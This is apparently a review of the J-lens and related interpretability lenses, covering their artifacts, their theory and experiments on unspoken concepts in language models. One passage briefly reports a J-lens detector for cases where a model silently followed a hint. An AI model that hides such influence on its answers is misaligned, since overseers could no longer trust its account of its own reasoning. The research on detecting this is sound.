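Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It is zero for a normal distribution, the bell curve that random noise often produces. If 99 tokens out of 100 score 0 and one scores 10, the excess kurtosis is about 95. A value near zero in the early layers suggests that no token stands out more than it would by chance.

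Persistence compares the top token at one position with the top token a few positions later. The baseline is the same readouts in shuffled order, which keeps words from counting as persistent merely because they are common. High persistence in the middle band suggests that readouts there often concern something longer-lasting than the current token.

The directions change too. In the early layers, the J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same word are almost at right angles. Between layers 38 and 58, their cosine similarity (0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions) rises to about 0.7. The readouts still differ a good deal in this range, where the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses.

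The percentages give only approximate boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues chose the upper boundary after looking at the measurements, and the next token sometimes appears well below it. Sampling only 25 layers also makes the changes look more abrupt. Nanda found a similar but less tidy pattern in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle band looked like two or three overlapping bands. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty in language models, applies it at two-thirds of the depth in three sizes of model, for example at layer 40 of 60. That is a reasonable default, but the paper's results varied substantially with depth.

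### Are the early layers really silent?

All of these measurements depend on the lens. The early layers may look noisy because they contain little that the model could put into words, or because they contain such content in a form the lens cannot read, since an average over so many later layers is a rough approximation. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the boundary without the lens. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists among the invited commentators, had asked whether the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input suddenly or gradually. The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. They measured how close the state at that position was to the state for each country alone.

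In the early layers, the state followed the proportions of the blend fairly smoothly. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. So something in the model does change at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. The earlier layers may still contain something the model could express, because when the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

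Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. They compare the averaged Jacobian with the best linear readout, meaning the matrix and constant that predict the average of the present and later final vectors with the smallest squared error. If y is that average, the matrix is

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression with vectors. If the states h follow a normal distribution, W* exactly equals the averaged Jacobian, by a result of the statistician Charles Stein. In one dimension, for example, if the inputs to the curve y = x² are normally distributed with an average of 3, the curve's average slope is 6, and the best-fitting line also has slope 6.

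In a real model, the layers above are not linear, so even the best matrix misses part of what they do. The states are also not normally distributed, so the averaged Jacobian differs from the best matrix. Yan and colleagues measured both errors layer by layer in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink toward the output. The approximation is therefore worst in the early layers, where the readouts are also worst. This makes it more plausible that the poor readouts reflect a limit of the lens, but we cannot infer from large errors what the early layers contain.

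### A slope or a best guess

If the states were normally distributed, averaging the effects of tiny changes would give exactly the same matrix as regression. This is awkward for the J-lens, because a map fitted by regression can skip ahead from "Mars" to "red", as the tuned lens did. It also complicates Nanda's explanation that the J-lens avoids this because a tiny change does not set off the further computation that a fully active concept would.

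Regression and the averaged Jacobian can give different results on the same prompts. Let x be the strength of "Mars" in a middle layer, and suppose x is close to 0 on most prompts and close to 10 on the rest. Suppose also that the layers above add nothing to "red" while x is below 4, increasing amounts between 4 and 6, and a constant 10 above 6. A tiny change in x near 0 or near 10 has no effect on "red", so the average slope is zero. But a line fitted to the same prompts runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and has a slope of 1. Regression therefore links "Mars" to "red" even though the averaged Jacobian shows no effect.

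If the strengths were normally distributed, some prompts would fall on the steep part between 4 and 6, and the average slope would match that of the fitted line. The J-lens may therefore be better at showing intermediate steps partly because real states violate the normality condition under which it would be the best linear readout. Dehaene and Naccache describe activity along J-lens directions as "spiky" and far from normal, which fits this account. The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in other ways, since it is fitted only to the next token and adds a constant vector.

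### How far ahead the lens reads

The average covers every later position, but the positions do not contribute equally. Yan and colleagues measured the influence of each position on each later one by the squared size of the Jacobian between them. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total influence, and this concentration increased with depth. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or a nearby one. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The lens therefore mostly reflects the near future and the effects of those few positions.

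They then built several versions of the lens from different pairs, using the same 200 text samples for each, and tested them on Qwen3-8B with the six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues had used. Next-token agreement is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, in which the top word is the actual next token. Concept recall is the number of layer-position combinations where the unspoken concept appears in the top ten. Both measures are averaged over the six tasks.

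| Pairs of positions in the average | Next-token agreement | Concept recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping the weaker pairs helped up to a point, which suggests that these pairs mostly add noise. But recall does not penalize showing a concept where the model does not represent it, so higher recall is not always better. The filtered versions also did slightly worse than the original on two-step facts. Yan and colleagues say the work is still in progress.

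The last two rows concern how much the later positions matter. Nanda pointed out that on Sonnet 4.5, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens, and concluded that later positions explain most of the J-lens's advantage. Gurnee and colleagues replied that the single-position lens is noticeably better in earlier layers. Their tests tend not to show this difference because they count a concept as found if it can be read at any layer, and the concept is often still present in later layers, where the logit lens can read it.

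Yan and colleagues' recall measure counts every layer separately, so it should show such an advantage. The same-position lens kept about nine-tenths of the full lens's recall and did better than the lens built only from later positions. Even on the rhyming task, it scored 18.84, against 19.54 for the full lens and 16.91 for the lens built only from later positions. This supports the authors' reply, although Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens in the comparison.

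It also means that a J-lens readout alone cannot show whether the model is disposed to say a word now, in ten tokens or only if someone asks, because the matrix combines effects on the next token with effects on much later tokens.

### The limits of a vocabulary

Each J-lens direction belongs to a token, and tokens do not match concepts one to one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on AI consciousness and welfare, point out in their commentary that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may all have separate tokens, while "sheepdog" may have none. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits, which probably has some representation of twenty-two but no single token for the lens to show. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limit and have begun to derive directions for longer phrases. In their readouts, the concept of a prompt injection appears as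 the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together.

Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of the model respond strongly to J-lens directions, and took this as a sign of a shared workspace. Butlin and colleagues also object that the method picks out directions that affect the output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if they had little else in common. This objection applies more to the workspace theory than to the readouts, because a single word in a readout can still be informative even if the concepts the lens finds do not form a unified system.

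False positives are the more serious concern for the readouts. Nanda calls averaging the Jacobian over ordinary text a "crude" method that will miss some concepts and report others wrongly, and expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues report that the top tokens at some positions make no sense to them. They do not know whether these tokens come from noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content they failed to recognize.

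## Off-task tokens that come from the readout itself

The readout always ranks some word first, even when the state doesn't encode one. Very common words, word fragments and certain odd tokens unrelated to the text come up far too often. Much of this has a known cause, and several newer lenses remove some of it.

### Common words win by default

Gupta and colleagues measured how often common tokens rank first in the readout. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia, then recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer as the model continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text and a third of the model's final predictions. At the first layer, one of these ten ranked first more than 75 percent of the time. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80 percent of these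 top-ranked common tokens, and nearly all of the rare tokens that had ranked first.

They call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In the early layers, few attention blocks have run, so the model has little context to use and common words are its best guesses.

But the pattern could also appear if the early layers made no prediction, because the tuned lens's constant vector can favour common words whatever the state contains. Suppose the model gives "the" an average probability of 6 percent, the highest of any token. A lens that got no information from the state would rank "the" first on every prompt, though the model outputs it only about 6 percent of the time.

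Gupta and colleagues tested altered versions of the lens and concluded that their results reflect information in the early layers. But the logit lens shows the opposite for the same model, giving the most frequent tokens far too little probability in those layers. A "the" at the top of an early readout is therefore weak evidence that "the" is a candidate in the model's computation.

A token can also rank high because its row in the unembedding matrix is long. Suppose two tokens' scores on unrelated text are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 because the second token's row is twice as long. The first token then scores above 3 about 0.13 percent of the time, and the second about 6.7 percent. A top-ten list contains only the highest scores, so the second token will appear in it much more often. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests this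 as one possible reason English words rank so high.

States from unrelated inputs also have a lot in common, and the lens reads what they share along with the rest. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) applied a version of the J-lens to models that take images as well as text. When they read the parts of the model that represent the image, the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for different images, above the name of the object shown.

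To correct this, they subtract the average state over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. For example, suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for a filler word and (0, 1) for "bicycle", and the state is (5, 1). The filler word scores 5 and "bicycle" scores 1. If the average state is (5, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1), so the filler word scores 0 and "bicycle" scores 1.

### A few large numbers

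Some entries of the residual stream are far larger than the others on almost every input. If one such outlier dimension has a value of 100 while the rest are around 1, a weight of only 0.05 on that dimension adds 5 to a token's score on nearly all of them.

The failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 had this problem. Its author compared how high the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better throughout the small model and in 22 of the medium model's 23 layers. After the author set all but the largest 1 percent of the J-lens matrix's entries to zero, the J-lens did better than the logit lens in 7 of the small model's 11 layers.

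The improvement did not depend on the prompts. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all generic filler. The remaining entries of the matrix traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. Commas and spaces are often the next token or close to it, so a lens that always ranks them high can score well on this kind of test without decoding any information from the model's activations.

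The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude Sonnet 4.5's next token, which makes the defeat of the unmodified version less surprising. The result at layer 9 of the small model is harder to dismiss. There, the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead, by 8 to 9 nats. A gap of 8 nats means the logit lens typically gave those tokens about 3,000 times as much probability.

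The replication has limits. The larger model has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The author first estimated the J-lens from only 30 sequences, though refitting it on 150 changed little. The tests also did not look for unspoken concepts, and finding those is the main reason to use the J-lens.

However, the choice of positions made a big difference. When the estimate included every position, the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in the early layers was about 8,300. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the rank to about 1,900, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to about 400. That was still far behind the logit lens, but the improvement shows that a few positions can badly distort the average.

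The first token is the most extreme case. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) measured the residual-stream vectors in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. At layer 8, the vector at the first token had a length of 941, compared with about 45 at other positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues more broadly that the J-lens averages Jacobians across positions where the model is doing very different things, and that some of these Jacobians are noisy or point to tokens that the state does not represent.

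### Errors that build up on the way down

Errors can accumulate from layer to layer in the J-lens's backward calculation. In *R-lens*, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that early J-lens readouts contained many "trash tokens", such as a row of asterisks, "euw", "zinho" and half of the Chinese word for "awkward". Their R-lens changes only the backward calculation, so the model runs as before, and the result is still one matrix per layer.

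One change concerns the nonlinear function in the feedforward blocks, which in many current models is

SiLU(z) = z × s(z), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

At z = −2, s(z) is 0.119 and the function's value is −0.238. The J-lens uses the function's slope there, which is −0.091, so a small increase in z lowers the output. The R-lens treats s(z) as a constant and uses 0.119 instead. This number doesn't give the effect of a small change in z, but multiplying it by z gives the function's value exactly, since 0.119 × (−2) = −0.238.

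The R-lens makes a similar correction where the model multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, multiplying each by the product's slope with respect to it gives 12 both times, for a total of 24, twice the actual product. The R-lens assigns each number half the product, or 6. It also treats the divisor in each layer's normalization as a constant.

Blank and colleagues compared the R-lens with the J-lens on prompts with a known unspoken word, and counted a success when that word appeared in the top ten. The R-lens did no better on the smallest models, but it beat the J-lens on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

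Individual examples show how much content the J-lens can miss. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position. On "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

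The researchers also tested the lens on 30 two-step questions by removing the direction for the unspoken word from the model's states near the end of the prompt. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller models when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. So, at least in larger models, the early layers seem to contain usable content that the J-lens does not show.

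In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which adds a fix for noisy positions to this backward calculation. The lens sorts each layer's states into clusters, estimates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds unspoken steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

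The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens after the calculation, which makes the list easier to read but could hide an odd word that is real. There are now enough of these lenses that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to them, points readers to a dedicated benchmark, WorkspaceBench.

### Concepts longer than a token

A better matrix does not help when the vocabulary has no token for the concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first identify a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Someone reading the list might well take "black" for noise, because a colour seems unrelated to a question about astronomy.

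Even a leading space can change how a word is split into tokens. In the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model that Huang and Wang discuss, "bicycle" is a single token with a space in front but splits into "b" and "icycle" without it. Huang and Wang therefore represent a concept by a set of tokens instead of by its name alone.

Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would not solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same sum. The paper's alternative, Concept Lens, works in two stages. It first takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens as possible first words and has the model complete each one with the original prompt in its context. The model might complete "black" as "black hole" or "black coffee".

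The second stage places each candidate in a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France. The model's states during the sentence about Paris still carry traces of the concept. Concept Lens subtracts the usual background from these states, averages them to get a direction for the whole phrase, and measures how well that direction matches the state being examined. The score does not depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase.

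As a check, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens, such as "airport", and split each in two. The direction they derived from "air" and "port" was closer to the J-lens direction for "airport" than to the J-lens direction for any of the other 499 words. The same was true for 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the words, depending on the model. Simpler methods based on the fragments reached at most 66.8 percent.

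The researchers tested Concept Lens on five models, using 2,400 prompts with an unspoken phrase. It ranked the phrase in the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5 percent when it started from the R-lens. An older method that needs a list of concepts in advance did so for 21.7 percent. Most failures came from the first stage, which produces the candidates. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 percent of cases.

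The first stage may also produce a sensible candidate that comes from the prompt and not from the state, because the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9 percent of the time when given the prompt and the correct first token. The method therefore relies on the second stage to reject phrases that fit the topic but are absent from the state.

### The next word crowds out the rest

The logit lens mostly shows the next token and other candidates for the position right after the one where it is applied. In Phi-2's middle layers, it gives words such as "not", "more" and "made" near the end of "The hot dog was". It gives nearly the same words for "The cold dog was", so they contain no information about food or animals.

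Tuomi reads the difference between two such prompts instead. If h₁ and h₂ are the states at the same layer and position in the two runs, the new scores are

W_U (h₁ − h₂) = W_U h₁ − W_U h₂

Subtracting one prompt from the other cancels out anything they share. For the hot dog prompt minus the cold dog prompt, the top words at the middle layers include "delicious" and "flavor". The reverse subtraction gives "grooming" and "Paw".

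The method can also bring out content that a position holds for later use, if both prompts have the same next token there. "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both continue with "is", which tops the ordinary late-layer readout at "Japan". After the subtraction, the two prompts look quite different:

| Position | Capital minus currency | Currency minus capital |
|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | location, capitals, city | currencies, denomination, devalue |
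| "is" | Tokyo, London, Paris, Beijing | yen, dollar, yuan |

At "Japan", the difference shows which relation the prompt is about. One token later, the next tokens differ, and the readout switches to possible answers. The words at "Japan" may reflect only what attention has copied from the earlier word "capital" or "currency", so they do not show that the model has already worked out "Tokyo" or "yen" there.

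A poorly matched pair creates new off-task tokens. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of only one of the dog prompts pushed the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from 4th to 13th place, behind "sold" and "more". In another test, Tuomi compared a prompt about someone reading a novel with one about someone watching a lecture. When both prompts ended in "dull", the readout gave "novels" and "lectures". When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", fragments such as "ers" and "ly" filled the list until the last few layers.

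Tuomi chose the published examples from several hundred readings, and many others were unreadable. The exact words also vary between models. In five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same contrast produced top-ten lists with an average overlap of 0.08, though every network distinguished the two prompts. The appearance of "denomination" is therefore evidence that the state separates currencies from capitals, but not that the model represents that word.

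### Checking a strange word

Suppose a middle-layer readout on "The Colosseum is in the city of" contained "Garland". A quick first check is to run a matched prompt without the suspected content, such as the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If "Garland" ranks just as high there, it has nothing to do with the Colosseum.

A reader who commented on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* ran a larger test of this kind, using a J-lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance. On matched prompts without a hint, it scored 0.591. The reader counted this as chance, though the uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5. A simple word-counting method scored 0.690, so most of the detector's success did not require looking inside the model.

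Shuffling the readouts between positions or prompts reveals words that rank high everywhere. The altered GPT-2 lens gave only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, so it would probably have scored about as well with its readouts shuffled between prompts.

Comparing two lenses helps if their errors differ. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, which makes the comparison easy. But a token that appears in both could still come from the readout, because both lenses use the same unembedding matrix and favour tokens with long rows in it. Researchers can test the other matrix, which is estimated from text, by refitting the lens on different text, perhaps in another language, or by leaving out the first positions. If "Garland" then disappears, it probably came from the estimate.

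None of these checks shows whether the model uses the word. Testing that requires an intervention, with random directions for comparison. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B sometimes adopted a value shown to it in an arithmetic problem. At the position of interest, the J-lens gave "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which look very much like signs of the model rejecting the value.

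The researchers swapped the part of the state that lies along J-lens directions between runs where the model accepted the value and runs where it did not. This had no effect, and the model still accepted the value 45 to 47 percent of the time. Swapping along random directions also had no effect, but swapping everything outside the J-lens directions reduced acceptance to zero. The words in the readout therefore did not drive the decision, though they looked relevant. They may still have been real content, since the model could have been preparing to write "but" or "incorrectly" in its explanation.

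## Off-task tokens that reflect what the model is holding or computing

Some off-task tokens name content that the model holds. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model something to think about while it writes unrelated text, so they know in advance which off-task words to look for.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. Other middle layers gave "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" and "imagery", which describe the side task. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the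 next token of the copied sentence.

In a second version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the readout began with "arithmetic" and "math", then showed "nine" (the intermediate value) in later layers and "seven" (the answer) later still. Neither number is in the prompt, so the model must have computed them, at that position or an earlier one.

A third version asked the model to count the characters in each line of a passage without saying the number. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens gave "lines" and "length", followed by "forty". The readout also contained 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", so the count may have been approximate.

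Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials of all three tasks on models of different sizes. In the citrus and arithmetic tasks, they counted a trial as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and position. Without an instruction about the target, the rate was close to zero. With an instruction to think about it, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, usually a larger share for larger models. An instruction to ignore the target gave a much lower rate, but still not zero. People show a similar effect when told not to think of a white bear.

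The near-zero baseline rules out words that rank high whatever the model is doing, since those would also appear without the instruction. It doesn't show that the model was following the instruction, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt can raise it in the readout almost as much as asking the model to focus on it. "Orange" could therefore appear partly because the model associates it with "citrus". That explanation works less well for "seven", which the model can only get by doing the sum.

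Telling the model "don't think about" a concept kept it out of the readout less well than telling it to "ignore" the concept. In a separate experiment with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept reached the top five in the readout in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" did in 82 percent. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. In the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, "fail" words reached the top five in 17 percent of trials and "damn" in 30 percent.

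"Damn" might mean that the model detected its failure, but it might also be a response to the instruction itself. The concept appeared almost every time, so there are hardly any successful attempts for comparison. The researchers call their interpretation speculative.

### Steps that the model uses but does not write

"Orange" had no visible effect on the copied sentence. To find out whether a model uses a word it doesn't write, researchers need a task in which changing that word should change the answer.

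One such prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues used the lens-coordinate swap to exchange "spider" for "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. A swap succeeded if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output. That happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some swaps may have failed because the J-lens direction only partly matches the model's own representation of the concept, so a failure doesn't show that the model skipped the middle step.

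Such a swap could also succeed for a less interesting reason. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the direction for "6". The swap would then add some of the "6" direction directly to the state, so the model would not need to compute how many legs an ant has.

To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and applied both kinds of swap at different ranges of layers. Once the model has looked up the number of legs, changing the animal should no longer affect the answer, but changing the number still should. If the animal swap worked only through a hidden "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the unspoken step, such as the animal, took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median in successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, so the layers in between seem to turn the animal into a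 number.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question.

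Swaps worked less well in the full set of tests, which also covered months, animals and number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words swapped least reliably. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not align with the tokens for number words.

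Some calculations need more than one unspoken step. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. At the last position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the readout around 71 percent of the way through the layers. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the values affected the answer at the same depths where they topped the readout.

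A readout can also show which of two options the model has settled on. In one test, the model was told that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and was asked to consider whether to repeat it or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the readout. Swapping the two strategies changed the answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one.

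These results don't show how much the model's computation depends on the part of its state that the lens can read. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder.

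The J-lens part typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate dropped to 6 percent, so the remainder had worked mostly by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

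This is the opposite of the result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems, where only the part outside the J-lens directions mattered. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither shows whether a readable word matters in a new case.

### Displayed but unused, used but not displayed

The same word in the same model can matter for one task and be irrelevant to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, followed by various questions. They then exchanged the J-lens directions for the passage's language and another language throughout the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" gave these results:

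| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

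For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. The model still detected it after the swap, although the readable label for the surrounding language was now also French.

The pattern held across eight passages. The model's answers to questions about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its continuations of the passage and its detection of a change of language were largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in every kind of task, so its presence did not indicate whether the model was using it.

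The swap covered only the question and left the passage intact, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage through attention. But the same passage was available when the model had to name the language, and it answered "French". The two kinds of task must rely on the information in different ways.

The readouts don't always show what a model is tracking. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, for example, a model has to keep track of the current line's length. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued one of them, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts.

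When the researchers asked for the line length, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the model answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions than before, although the answer contained none.

They also swapped every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. The answers changed from "46" to "65" and from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence on their own, because a swap does almost nothing if neither number is present. The model also broke the lines correctly with no number in the readout, which is better evidence. It must track the length in some form that the lens doesn't show.

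The result was similar for grammar. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When asked what part of speech would come next, the model answered "adjective", and the word appeared in the readouts at three positions in the same passage. Both answers fit the grammar, but the label appeared only when the question was about parts of speech, so we can infer little from a word's absence about what information the model has or uses.

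A broader experiment suggests which tasks depend on readable content. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's component along the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words likely to come next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

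Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps presumably reduces how much the model has to hold internally. The researchers distinguish "automatic" from "flexible" tasks, but they can't yet predict which group a new task will belong to.

### What one word in the list stands for

Even when a word in the readout reflects real content, the model may not be holding that particular word. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readout consisted mostly of animal words, including some the model had not yet read.

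Gurnee and colleagues measured this with lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the list's words ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the middle band. The top 25 can differ between layers, so the count can exceed 25.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were visible at any comma, no matter how long the list was. Only one or two were visible at a single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were visible after the first few items, including dozens that the model had not yet read.

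This is a problem for using readouts to detect planning. Suppose a researcher measures how often a word appears in the readout before it appears in the text. On a list of animals, the score would be close to perfect because the readout reflects the category, which includes the later words. The score would be this high even though the model did not generate the list and could not predict its order. A fair test would compare how often the readout contains words that appear later in the text with how often it contains words from the same category that don't.

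Words could stay in the readout long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same. When a list changed from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists of four blocks of 20 words, each category mostly disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. A word that persists across many positions may therefore mean only that the topic hasn't changed.

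The number of ideas a model can hold at once is hard to determine. In the middle band, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active above chance at one position, and together they account for less than a tenth of the state's variance. Anthropic describes this as holding a few dozen concepts at a time, though the number of separate ideas may be smaller, since "shark", "whale" and "ocean" may together represent one concept.

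How the model has to use the content also seems to matter. The model could hold two concepts at once, even at the same token, when told to think about both, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic silently while holding an unrelated concept.

### Answers that do not reach the output

A middle layer can contain the right answer to a question that the model then gets wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied this in open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is".

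The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the three.

Yet linear probes could recover the correct count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. The researchers tested the probes on words they had not been trained on, so they could not have memorized the counts. The probes worked whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80 percent in every layer at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, so some of the information was apparently lost between the two positions.

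Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to see where the models went wrong. At each layer, they measured the gap

Δp = p(the model's answer) − p(the correct answer)

On prompts that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feedforward block by about 8. The feedforward block one layer earlier added about 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feedforward block added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the late increase. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a few late components suppress the correct answer.

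The gap alone doesn't establish suppression. The researchers chose only prompts with wrong answers, which guaranteed that the gap would be above zero at the final layer but didn't determine where it would grow. The gap can also widen without anything lowering the correct answer's logit. Suppose the three counts have equal logits and probabilities of one third. If a late layer adds 2 to the logit for "1", its probability rises to 0.79 and the other two fall to 0.11 each. The gap between "1" and "2" grows from 0 to 0.68, although the logit for "2" hasn't changed.

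Activation patching provides some direct evidence that late layers can suppress the right answer. When researchers restored the output of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B from a run on the original prompt, the correct answer became less likely. Whether late layers suppress the right answer or promote the wrong one, information in a middle layer doesn't always determine what the model writes.

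The evidence for the correct count comes from probes trained with the right answers, so it doesn't show that the correct number would have stood out in a readout. Gurnee and colleagues report a case in which the unspoken word was visible.

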